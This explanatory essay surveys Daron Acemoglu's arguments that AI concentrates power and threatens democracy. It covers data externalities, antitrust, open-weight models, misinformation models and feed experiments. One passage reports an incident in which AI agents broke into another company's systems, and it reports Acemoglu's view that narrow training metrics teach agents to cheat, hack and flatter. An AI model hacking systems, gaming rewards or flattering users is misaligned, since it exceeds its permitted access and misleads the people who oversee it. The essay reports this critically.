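# Daron Acemoglu on AI, the concentration of power and threats to democracy

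## Acemoglu's theory of power and how AI enters it

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on political institutions, growth and technology. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. For most of the past decade he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the path AI developers now follow moves power from workers and citizens to a few firms and governments, and so weakens democracy. He thinks that people with power chose this path, and that a society with enough say in the matter could choose one without these effects.

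Most of the models behind this claim show that a harm could happen under certain assumptions, not that it has happened. The claim also depends on a theory of power that Acemoglu built largely from history, so this section explains that theory first.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson ask why liberty is so rare. They compare the power of the state (to make laws, raise taxes and settle disputes) with the power of society, meaning the ability of ordinary people to organise, watch officials and refuse them. They call a strong state over a weak society despotic, because it keeps order but its rulers can treat people as they please. They call the state absent where it barely exists and society is strong. People there don't live under a tyrant, but no one can stop feuds or protect those whom custom treats badly. The shackled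 state lies between these two. It is strong enough to enforce the law, and society is strong enough to hold it to account. Acemoglu and Robinson call this balance, in which liberty can last, the narrow corridor.

Staying in the corridor takes constant effort. States keep acquiring new abilities to deal with new problems, and a society that stands still can no longer follow what officials are doing. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The country drifts toward despotism if the state pulls ahead, while the state becomes unable to do its job if society does.

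Ancient Athens is one of their main examples. In 594 BC, when rich families dominated the city and a poor farmer could fall into bondage for debt, the Athenians gave Solon the authority to rewrite their laws. He banned loans secured on the borrower's own person and gave poorer citizens a place in the assembly. Some ninety years later Cleisthenes replaced the old tribes, which rested on kinship, with ten new ones that rested on where people lived. The Athenians also gained the power of ostracism: once a year they could decide to hold a ballot, and the man who lost it went into exile for ten years. So the state became more capable, and citizens acquired a means of removing anyone who looked likely to capture it. Each change made the other easier to accept. (Women and enslaved people had no part in any of this.)

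AI could let a government read every message, so that it needs fewer informers, and let a firm replace its staff, so that it has less reason to listen to them. It would then strengthen the state, or the people who own the machines, more than it strengthens society, and the race would tip in their favour. This last step is an inference from the 2019 model. Acemoglu's own arguments about AI and democracy mostly concern particular mechanisms, and the general principle he offers is looser. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a free society needs decentralisation and that the current approach to AI "has a centralizing element". Cowen objected that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make such power hard to concentrate. Acemoglu said he was undecided.

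The corridor also has no clear place for a company like OpenAI, because one axis is for the state and the other is for society. A theory of the people who own and design technology comes only in a later book.

### Who chooses the direction of technology

*Power and Progress* (2023), which Acemoglu wrote with Johnson, is a history of who gained from a thousand years of new machines. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only when the new technology makes workers more useful, instead of merely replacing them, and when workers are strong enough to claim part of the gain. They reject the belief that it sooner or later raises wages by itself. Workers' strength is one form of countervailing power, the ability of workers, voters and civil society to resist those who control wealth, technology or the state.

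In early industrial Britain, mechanised spinning and weaving made factory owners rich, while real wages hardly moved for decades and the working day grew longer. Wages began to rise substantially only towards the middle of the nineteenth century, when railways and later industries created new kinds of work, and when unions, factory laws and a wider franchise gave workers some leverage.

Acemoglu argues that people choose the direction of technology, meaning which of its many possible uses to develop. Those who make the choice usually do so by persuading others. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of Ferdinand de Lesseps, whose success with the Suez Canal gave him such authority that investors backed his plan for a sea-level canal at Panama, which failed and cost some 20,000 lives. They conclude that a compelling vision can lead a whole society down a bad path when the person promoting it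 has status and access.

A more recent case suggests that the choice is real. Acemoglu told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German car makers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, while American companies did not. The machines were similar, but the results for workers differed. He told MIT that history's other lesson is that "an alternative path is often open".

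Acemoglu sees two broad paths for AI. Automation transfers tasks from workers to machines or software. Pro-worker AI lets workers do new or more skilled tasks, for instance by giving a nurse or an electrician the information to handle problems that used to be beyond them. He gives little weight to doing the old job faster. He told Fortune (2026) that podcasts were an example of something new because they "massively expanded the demand for news". He accepts automation, which has spared people a great deal of back-breaking work, but objects to a course that consists of little else. He told Cowen that the change has to start with the ambitions of the people who build AI, with public policy in a supporting role, and he does not want a regulator to approve only pro-worker systems.

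Acemoglu and Johnson connect this book to AI themselves in its closing chapters, and Acemoglu has since put the connection in openly political terms. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of Acemoglu's posts with Gans's replies. Acemoglu wrote there that if AI is going to transform jobs, science and politics, democratic institutions should decide its direction, rather than experts deciding it for them. He set out the opposing case fairly: polarised voters decide badly, most citizens do not understand the technology, competition keeps the labs in line, and the people who run them are ethical enough to trust. On polarisation, he answered that societies can overcome it and that big challenges sometimes bring them together. That is true and a reason for hope, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that AI will bring them together.

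The economist Joshua Gans accepts much of Acemoglu's premise. In machine learning, he writes, "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the goal that training rewards, so the preferences of people inside the labs do reach everyone else. But he disagrees with Acemoglu about the remedy. He thinks confining AI to safe and narrow domains would leave experimentation in the hands of a few. If he is right, the remedy would concentrate some of the power that Acemoglu wants to spread.

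### *Harms of AI*

Acemoglu set out most of the mechanisms in *Harms of AI* (2021), before ChatGPT was released. He traced a range of economic and political harms to one source, the use of AI "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens".

Some of AI's harms come from data. When one person shares her data, she also reveals facts about people like her (economists call this a data externality), so firms can collect a great deal of information for very little money. Other harms arise at work, where employers may automate more than is good for society and use AI to monitor the remaining staff. The political harms begin with algorithmic feeds, in which software chooses and orders posts by predicting what will hold the user's attention. Feeds can help create echo chambers, networks in which people mostly receive messages from others who share their views. Echo chambers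 can add to polarisation, in which voters' beliefs or parties' positions spread away from the middle. Governments can also use AI to find and suppress dissent. Automation itself may damage democracy, because workers are easier to ignore when employers can do without them.

Acemoglu opens the 2023 version of *Harms of AI*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, by warning that its arguments are theoretical and that there is not yet enough evidence to judge whether the mechanisms matter in practice. He adds that he is not particularly opposed to AI, which he calls hugely promising, and that corporate power, bad labour relations and polarisation predate it. In his view, AI makes these problems worse because people can apply it almost anywhere, and the decisions about it lie with "a very small group of top executives and engineers".

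Acemoglu thinks these harms are worth listing even though they may turn out to be small. Once a harm has fully arrived, it may be hard or impossible to reverse, so it helps to know in advance what to look for. The same reasoning supports precautionary regulation, meaning rules that slow a technology's use before anyone has proved harm. It is a sensible reason to study the mechanisms, but whether it justifies acting on them depends on how likely and how lasting each harm is, neither of which can be determined from a theoretical model.

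### How capable he thinks AI is

In the 2021 paper, Acemoglu said little about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and judged the fears about it somewhat overblown. In a newspaper column that year he went further, advising readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" because AI was already doing harm. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that this does not follow, just as hurricanes and wildfires today are no reason to stop worrying about a climate famine in 2100. Alexander was right about the logic, since a present harm and a future one can both be real. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) said he did not believe that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was feasible within the next several decades.

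By 2026 Acemoglu had a much higher opinion of AI's capabilities. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words with no real capability. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in the interview *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that anyone who still believes this must have their "head in the sand", and he praised what the models now do in coding, science and mathematical proof.

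Acemoglu's economic forecast has shifted less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He suspected that even this was too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and check.

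When Cowen asked Acemoglu in July 2026 whether he would revise the number, he said yes, "a little bit, but not radically". He said the models had advanced faster than he expected, but off-the-shelf applications for ordinary firms had been slow to appear. AI agents might change that within two or three years, which he said would be "a game-changer". Cowen suggested that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year was easy to imagine, which is more than seven times the 2024 ceiling. Acemoglu said only that he wished it were so. He expects one or two very good years in the decade to 2034.

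Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity only a little, but he is deeply worried about its effect on democracy. The two views are consistent if firms adopt machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, so that jobs disappear and output hardly grows. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies. His worry also applies if AI becomes very capable. He told Lichtenberg that he did not think a liberal democracy could survive if well over half the population became jobless and felt dispensable, and it would take very capable AI to bring that about.

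Acemoglu's latest position keeps some of his old scepticism about superintelligence. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he wrote about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed training that relentlessly rewards narrow scores such as user approval or task completion, and called the result "distorted intelligence". He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. But although he once told people to stop worrying about a rogue superintelligence, in the same article he calls preventing one "the more urgent challenge" compared with the broader problem of whose objectives AI serves. Gans doubts the contrast between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, since a system can be both, and AI safety researchers have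 traditionally feared that combination.

### *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*

Acemoglu's book of August 2026 makes his argument about technology part of a broader account of why liberal democracy is in trouble. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) describes how democratic participation grew along with the industrial economy in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Shared prosperity was the system's main promise, and for Acemoglu it also held the system together. In the post-industrial economy, he writes, automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". Educated professionals grew in number and influence and took over the centre-left, which kept quiet as inequality grew. Many working-class voters switched to the right. He and the political scientist Mounk also discussed a cultural backlash against what many people saw as "social engineering"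 by that professional class. Acemoglu places himself on the liberal left, so this is partly self-criticism.

In the book, freedom means nondomination, an idea that goes back to the Roman republic. Freedom as noninterference means being left alone, usually by the state. Nondomination is more demanding because it requires protection against anyone with far greater power, and Acemoglu thinks people can secure it only together. The idea fits his worries about AI because employers and platforms can dominate people, as governments can.

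Cowen pressed Acemoglu on what should happen when the two kinds of freedom clash. Acemoglu admitted that he had no perfect answer and no external standard to appeal to. Beyond a core of individual liberty, he wants societies to seek consensus, and he rejects any fixed book of higher values. His approach therefore depends heavily on people's ability to agree. In an interview quoted in MIT News' *A Nobel-Winning Economist Has a Warning for Democrats*, he said that people still share "a deep sense of fairness", which polarisation, bad leadership and social media have obscured. If so, anything that damages public debate also weakens the basis of his liberalism.

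Acemoglu calls his proposed remedy "working-class liberalism". It would give working people a larger share of the gains and a larger say, and leave communities room for their own practices and values. The programme includes pro-worker AI, a stronger safety net, more redistribution, changes to how governments tax capital gains and wages, and limits on the dominance of big technology companies.

Marc Levinson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The wrong prescription for liberal democracy's ills* (2026), thinks this misses the underlying cause, which is weak productivity. Voters judge democracy by what it delivers, and a slow-growing economy has less to deliver, however fairly a government divides it. Two months earlier, Acemoglu had answered a related challenge from Cowen, who told him that automation had created the link between mass production and prosperity. Acemoglu replied that post-war wages rose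 so fast because new tasks appeared alongside automation, and that such tasks now account for 40 to 50 percent of human work in the United States. This is a good reply to anyone who expects growth to spread by itself, but a weaker one to Levinson, who can accept all of it and still ask where the growth will come from. Acemoglu's own modest forecast for AI makes that question harder for him to answer.

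Gerard Di Trolio responds to Acemoglu from the left in *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (Jacobin, 2026). He welcomes the attention to who controls technology but wants a fuller account of class, war and worker organisation. He also doubts that Acemoglu's theory, which links high-tech innovation to open and inclusive institutions, can explain why China is now at the technological frontier in several industries.

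The complaint about class has some force. Acemoglu told Cowen that the working class is everyone who lives mostly from the labour market, and he agreed that this includes MIT's professors, though only at the edge. A class that wide has no obvious organisation of its own. He concedes that the old industrial working class has gone, and with it the basis of Scandinavian-style, union-centred social democracy. But in *Power and Progress*, unions helped turn higher productivity into higher pay, and he has yet to name anything of comparable strength to replace them.

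*The Economist* attacked Acemoglu from a different position that August, calling him "oddly unconvincing" and too gloomy about AI. He took it personally enough to reply in public, according to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026). A Project Syndicate commentary in the Dhaka Courier defended him, arguing that the magazine had used old academic disputes to weaken an opponent on AI policy. That may be true, but the magazine's motives don't affect whether his assumptions about AI are sound.

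## How AI concentrates power in a few firms, and whether antitrust would help

AI companies need data about people, and Acemoglu thinks they get it too cheaply. Most users hand it over in return for a free service. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain this by a data externality, whereas many economists read it as a sign that users put little value on privacy. Once people who resemble a user have sold their data, a platform can guess most of what she might have kept private. She then has little reason to refuse and will sell her data for almost nothing, however much she values her privacy.

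### How one person's data makes another's cheap

In the model, a platform wants to predict a trait of each user, such as her taste in clothes. Each user has data that gives a rough indication of her trait, and the platform makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer for it. She accepts if the payment covers the additional privacy she would lose by selling. She ignores what other people's data has already revealed about her, because refusing would not restore that privacy.

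Acemoglu uses a version with two users in *Harms of AI*; the numbers here are only illustrative. Each user's trait has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two traits is 0.9. Each user's data equals her trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. With no data, the platform's average squared error in guessing a trait is 1, and "leaked information" means any reduction in that error. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform, while user 1 values her privacy at 0.5 a unit and user 2 values hers at 2. If their traits were unrelated, the market would reach the right outcome, with user 1 selling her data and user 2 asking more for hers than the platform would pay.

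But the traits are related. If only user 1 sells, the leak about her is 0.5, and the leak about user 2, who has shared nothing, is 0.9² ÷ 2 = 0.405. If user 2 sells as well, the leak about each of them rises to 0.627. On her own, user 2 would have wanted 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 for her data. Once user 1 has sold, user 2 would accept 2 × (0.627 − 0.405), or about 0.44. User 1's price drops too, from 0.25 to 0.11, because user 2's data also reveals information about user 1.

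| Who sells | Leak about user 1 | Leak about user 2 | Platform pays | Platform earns | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 1 only | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.250 | 0.655 | −0.155 |
| Both | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.555 | 0.699 | −0.313 |

The platform buys data from both users and earns about 0.70. The users together lose about 1.01, so society loses about 0.31 and would be better off with no trade in data. The platform pays user 2 more (0.44) than her data adds to its knowledge (0.35), because buying from her lets it pay user 1 less. The harm has no upper limit. If user 2 valued her privacy at 10, the platform would buy only from user 1, and user 2 would lose about 4 without being paid.

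Two assumptions matter a good deal here. The first is that people value privacy differently. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market does much less damage when everyone values it equally. With the correlation above, if both users value privacy at the same amount, the sale is efficient up to a value of 1 and the platform stops buying at about 2.8, so the sale does harm only between those values. The second assumption is that the platform gets the outcome it prefers whenever more than one is stable. At prices of 0.11 and 0.44, both users could also refuse, and neither would regret it. If each could count on the other to refuse, the platform would do better to pay user 1 her full 0.25 and not buy user 2's data, which would halve the loss to society.

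The larger uncertainty is how much people value their privacy. In VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that studies which find people unwilling to pay for privacy may only reflect how little privacy those people have left to protect. This is a good reason not to treat low prices as proof that people value privacy little, but it does not show that they value it highly. Other economists, including Google's Hal Varian, have argued that markets produce too little data sharing, because data helps companies innovate and serve people better. The model cannot settle this dispute, but it does suggest where to look for the problem. In a VoxEU column on the dangers of unregulated AI, Acemoglu wrote that it is most likely when users directly reveal facts about their friends and contacts, or when they belong to the same narrow demographic group.

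### Why he doubts that competition will fix it

Acemoglu and colleagues find that adding rival platforms to the model, the usual remedy for a powerful buyer, leaves data prices too low and may reduce welfare further. Prices stay low because when one user sells her data, she also reveals information about another, whichever company buys it. The welfare finding means only that competition can do harm under some conditions, not that it usually does.

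*Harms of AI* separately argues that a data advantage can raise the prices consumers pay, even when firms compete. If one of two competing firms has much better data about its customers, it can offer them a better product but also charge them more, and the other firm can do little to stop it. Worse, the other firm may be able to raise its own prices, because its rival has become more expensive. In a 2021 talk, Acemoglu listed competition as a non-starter for dealing with AI's harms, along with the hope that further innovation would fix them.

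Acemoglu seems lukewarm about antitrust, although he told Granados (2025), in *Daron Acemoglu*, an interview for the Spanish magazine Ethic, that there have never been companies as powerful as the big technology firms. In *Written Testimony* (2023), he gave the US Senate a list of policy ideas and put antitrust last. He wrote that reducing the dominance of a few firms "may be important as well", but he did not ask the senators to break up any of them.

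*Power and Progress*, published earlier that year, is more favorable to break-ups. Acemoglu and Johnson consider them a useful complement to redirecting technology, but inadequate without it. If Meta had to divest Instagram and WhatsApp, the separate companies could still make their money from advertising, and each would have the same reason to collect data and hold people's attention.

This argument is convincing about data but less so about power. Three companies might collect as much data as one, but no single owner would control it all, and each would have less money and fewer users to help it resist a government. The model counts gains and losses from prices and privacy but leaves out companies' political power, so even where competition lowers welfare in the model, smaller companies might still be easier to govern. Acemoglu's own first principle for regulating AI, in the 2021 talk,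 was to reduce the power of corporations and governments, and a break-up would reduce corporate power fairly directly.

### Giving people rights over their data

In the same testimony, Acemoglu asked for laws that give workers and citizens property rights in their data. He thinks developers have little reason to invest in better data while they can use so much for free. If they had to pay, they might make that investment, and fewer of them might build a business on maximising attention. He also wanted clearer legal limits on what data platforms may collect, and a tax on digital advertising, partly so that subscription services could compete with companies that rely on ads.

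His own model raises a problem for property rights over data. Each user in *Too Much Data* already owns her data and can refuse an offer, and the market still fails. Ownership would give user 2 a legal claim to her own records, but user 1 could still sell records that reveal most of the same facts. Individual rights might therefore achieve little unless people can use them together. The testimony cites the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who have proposed organisations that would bargain over data on behalf of many people. Such organisations would help in the illustration above, where the users do better if each can count on the other to refuse to sell.

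*Too Much Data* suggests a more technical remedy, in which a mediator removes whatever a person's data reveals about other people before a platform buys it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this decorrelation. It differs from anonymisation, which hides the identity of the person sharing the data. They also consider taxes. A tax set separately for each person could restore the best outcome, but they call it impractical, and a single tax on all data sales would help only under some conditions.

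It's a clever idea, but the mediator would have to know a lot about user 2 to work out what to remove, so somebody would still hold the whole pool of data. The idea is also better suited to targeted advertising than to language models. An advertiser wants to predict what a particular person will do, while a language model is useful largely because it has learned what many people's writing has in common.

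### Do open-weight models spread the power?

Acemoglu described two possible futures for the AI industry in his Senate testimony. In one, open models and many small providers would keep the market fairly competitive. He thought this would stop anyone monopolising the tools and the data behind them, but would not solve the other problems. In the other, a few companies with a lead in data and in large all-purpose models would dominate, take most of the profits and gain more influence over the technology's direction.

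By July 2026, Cowen thought the first future had more or less arrived. He told Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler that many large American companies were using open-weight models, often Chinese ones, which some people estimated were only nine months behind the best proprietary systems. He therefore doubted that anyone could centralise the power, and he expected the gains to go to users, as they had with electricity and antibiotics.

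Acemoglu agreed that the companies that build the largest models may not keep the profits, because rivals find it increasingly easy to distil a model, meaning to train a cheaper one on its outputs. He put the probability at "30 percent or so" and admitted he was making the number up. Cowen asked why it wasn't 95 percent. Acemoglu pointed to the investment in AI companies and their valuations, which make sense only if investors expect a few winners. He also cited the rivalry between the United States and China, which both countries treat as a race that someone will win.

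The 30 percent chance covers any future in which the makers of the big models do not end up dominant, including one in which the money goes to a chip company such as Nvidia. Power would then have moved without spreading much, so Acemoglu must think a properly dispersed outcome is less likely than 30 percent. His evidence from investment is not very strong, though. High valuations show what investors hope for, and several companies can each raise money on the hope of winning a market that none of them ends up dominating.

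Evidence from later in 2026 supports Cowen on who uses the models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) described a congressional report of 20 November. The Republican chairs of two House committees found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. A company that can download a good model does not have to accept whatever terms OpenAI or Anthropic sets.

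According to the same report, the chairs consider the Chinese models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, while building up American open models to replace them. If Congress passed these restrictions and the replacements never came, American companies would have fewer options. These companies also depend on Chinese developers continuing to release their weights, which no one can force them to do.

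Computing power is a better argument for Acemoglu. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure how much of the world's computing power a few firms own, but it does suggest that few organisations can build on the largest scale. Anyone can download an older open-weight model, but training a new one takes a huge number of chips. Open weights have therefore spread the use of AI much further than the power to decide how it develops, which is what Acemoglu cares about most.

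Acemoglu would prefer many domain-specific models, each trained on high-quality data for a particular job. He told Cowen that this would decentralise AI better, and that China was doing more of it than the United States. He has since weakened the idea in his article on distorted intelligence, where he says the more realistic version is domain-specific applications that use only some of the capabilities of a large general model. If so, the companies that own the general models would stay at the centre of the industry, and many smaller companies would depend on them.

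### Whose objectives does AI serve?

Acemoglu's article on distorted intelligence is mostly about training, but it also has a political argument. AI companies say they want models that follow human objectives, and he asks which humans and whose objectives they mean. Even a perfectly obedient model would leave that question open. He writes that the wealth and political influence of AI leaders "have multiplied astronomically", and that their interests differ from those of American workers, let alone people in the developing world. Two years earlier, in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) similarly argued that people should stop treating AI as though it were human and pay attention to who controls it.

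Acemoglu thinks the problem starts with how the industry sees itself. In Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), he described a vision of AI in which geniuses build machines that collect all the data and make better decisions for everyone else. He called this "fundamentally anti-democratic". That would be true even if the decisions were good, because the people affected would have no part in making them.

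The same objection led him to demand in October 2026 that democratic institutions decide AI's direction. He finds it hard to reconcile the claim that AI will change almost everything with the advice to leave it to experts, and he thinks relying too much on technocracy could be dangerous.

In *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), the economist Maximilian Kasy agrees with Acemoglu and makes the demand more specific. He describes AI as the optimisation of a reward using data. Someone has to define the reward, own the data and carry out the optimisation, and Kasy wants democratic control of each. Separating these tasks is helpful because the law could treat them differently. For example, Parliament might leave the optimisation to engineers but restrict the data they use and forbid certain goals.

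A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, disagrees with a similar call for democratic input. It argues that political and regulatory institutions can't manage the effects of a new technology if those effects are complex and no one can foresee them. This is a serious objection to a government planning the industry in detail, but less so to one forbidding a few uses or limiting who may own what, and the companies can't foresee the effects either.

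Gans is a more sympathetic critic. He worries that the rest of us may not notice the biases of the people in the labs, who choose what AI is rewarded for. Films, he points out, have mostly shown AI escaping its makers' intentions instead. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, which was that no democracy has ever adopted a constitution without a public convention. Gans's diagnosis is therefore fairly close to Acemoglu's.

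Acemoglu and Gans disagree about what to do. Acemoglu recommends simpler measures of success that are harder to game, and models that stay within clearly defined domains such as legal work. Gans describes this as putting walls around the use of AI, much as a laboratory would confine a man-made pathogen. He argues that it would leave experimentation to a few and slow discovery. Under such rules, he says, most people would never have tried AI and start-ups would have had no chance. He also thinks the approach resembles the top-down engineering of society that Acemoglu criticises in his own book.

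Gans would rather deal with AI's faults as they appear. He is optimistic because people have "managed to learn to live with and manage people with all their distortions". But a flaw in a popular model reaches millions of users at once, whereas a flawed person usually harms those around him. Gans's point about experimentation is harder to answer, because large companies can generally afford to prove to a regulator that a use is safe, and small ones often can't. Restricting only the most capable systems or the most dangerous uses could reduce this disadvantage, but Acemoglu's article does not explain who would decide what to restrict.

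### What the industry's money bought in 2026

Acemoglu's argument also assumes that wealth turns into political influence. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a partial test of this, because AI companies and investors had put a lot of money into them. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

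The industry's campaign spending seems to have achieved little. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring AI safety had done well. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. These results suggest that a few rich companies cannot simply buy the politicians they want.

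This is weak evidence against a crude version of Acemoglu's claim. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so many of the industry's candidates may have lost for unrelated reasons. Companies can also gain influence through persuasion, as de Lesseps did when he won backing for the Panama canal. A company whose candidates lose can still have its staff advise the people who write the rules. The new Congress will be a better test of that influence, although President Trump would still have to sign any law it passes.

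## How platforms shape what voters believe, and the rules Acemoglu proposes

Acemoglu thinks a democracy works only if voters have a roughly accurate picture of what their government is doing. In an August interview with Bloomberg, reported by the digital advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026), he said that "information relevant for politics in some level is a public good". His example was a mayor who improves public services but finds it very hard to govern because social media presents the record as a complete failure.

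Acemoglu uses models to try to explain why social media companies might spread misleading political material even though they mostly want to sell advertising and have no particular reason to mislead voters.

### Why a platform would separate its users

In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) assume that each user has a prior belief about a political question, such as which of two candidates is better qualified, and updates it correctly by the rules of probability. Users then see an article with a left-wing or right-wing message. They can tell how reliable it looks but don't know whether it is true. They can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means calling it out as misinformation. Users gain from sharing true articles and from having others reshare them, and lose from sharing false ones and from others disliking what they share.

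A user is more likely to believe an article that fits her views, so she tends to share articles she agrees with and dislike those she disagrees with. If she is unsure whether an article is true, she may share it with people who agree with her but not with people who might call her out.

The platform decides who sees whose posts and wants as many users as possible to share articles. In one of the paper's examples, an article with a right-wing message has a one in three chance of being true. True articles always favour the better candidate, while false ones favour either at random. Half the users think there is a 75% chance that the right-wing candidate is better, and the other half think the chance is 25%. By Bayes' rule, right-wing users think the article has a 43% chance of being true, and left-wing users think it has a 20% chance.

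A user gains 1 from sharing a true article and loses 1 from sharing a false one, so a right-wing user expects to lose 0.14. If only the right-wing half of users can see her post and they all reshare it, their approval adds 0.25, so she gains overall. If everyone can see it, the left-wing half's dislikes will cancel out the approval, so she will ignore the article. The platform can therefore raise the proportion of users who share the article from zero to half by separating the two camps.

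If the article instead has a two-in-three chance of being true, left-wing users think it is as likely to be true as false. They no longer find it worth disliking, and will share it if they expect others to. The platform then does better by mixing all users, because separating them would only shrink the article's audience.

Acemoglu and his co-authors prove a general version of this. The platform separates the camps completely when an article's reliability is below a threshold, and connects everyone when it is above. The threshold is higher when opinion is more polarised or the topic more divisive, so in a divided society the platform creates echo chambers even for moderately reliable articles.

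This result doesn't quite match what Acemoglu says about social media. In the model, an extreme left-wing user sees every left-wing article but only the more reliable right-wing ones, because the platform hides the rest from users likely to object. But Acemoglu told Bloomberg that feeds amplify the most incendiary material, the kind "that angers the other side", which means the other side must see it. The two accounts differ because a dislike in the model stops an article from spreading and earns the platform nothing, whereas an angry comment on a real platform also counts as engagement.

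Evidence on why people share is mixed. *The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which concern for reputation mattered more than persuading others or signalling party allegiance, as the model assumes. But it also cites a Reddit study in which downvotes led some people to post more. If criticism encourages people, mixing the two camps will do less to restrain them.

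### From feeds to elections

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius applied the argument to elections in *AI and Social Media* (2025). In the textbook account of two-party competition, both parties move towards the voter in the middle, because the party that wins that vote wins the election. Separated feeds weaken this incentive, because voters who rarely see anything that challenges their views move further apart, and each party follows its own more extreme supporters.

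Targeted advertising is a second channel. Some voters in the model are naive, meaning incorrect information in an advertisement can convince them. AI helps parties find these voters and write advertisements for them. A party that can win votes this way has less need to win them with moderate policies. Competition between the parties also makes advertising more profitable for the platform, which then has less reason to charge for subscriptions instead.

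The advertising channel disappears when one party dominates, because advertisements are then unlikely to change who wins and the platform earns more from subscriptions. So this harm should be worst where elections are close, which is usually a sign of a healthy democracy.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied how an $8.9 million digital advertising campaign against Donald Trump affected turnout among 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, the campaign raised turnout among people who leaned towards Joe Biden by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it among those who leaned towards Trump by 0.3 points, but had no effect on overall turnout. These effects are small, though they could matter in a state that a candidate wins by a few thousand votes. The campaign also took place before parties could use generative AI to write a different advertisement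 for each voter.

### Weaknesses that users do not know they have

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues ask when a platform's knowledge of its users harms them. A platform that knows what people like can recommend better products, but it may also know what will fool them. The working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the example of companies that estimate people's "prime vulnerability moments" and then send them advertisements for beauty products.

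In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and she learns about its quality by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults don't show for a while. The platform can use the behaviour of similar users to tell which products are glossy. The user can't tell, and doesn't realise that the platform can. If she did, she would be suspicious of the offer itself.

The result depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose an ordinary bad product takes a month, on average, to reveal its faults. If gloss lasts ten months on average, about 82% of glossy products will show no faults in the first three months. If it lasts half a month, only about 10% will. When gloss wears off quickly, the platform gains little by exploiting it and mostly uses its knowledge to help users find better products. When gloss lasts, the platform steers users towards glossy products, leaving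 users worse off than if the platform had known nothing. A larger range of products makes this worse, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

The paper is about shopping, but extending it to politics seems natural, because voters may wait years to learn whether a policy works, and even then they may not know what caused the result. Political gloss should therefore last a long time. But a politician has opponents who are eager to point out the faults in his promises, and the model includes no one in that role. Whether their warnings reach the right voters depends on the feed.

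### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Several experiments have tested something close to Acemoglu's proposals. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a random share of more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more material from untrustworthy sources on both. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not measurably change.

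Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested echo chambers more directly by showing some of roughly 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. This too had no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims.

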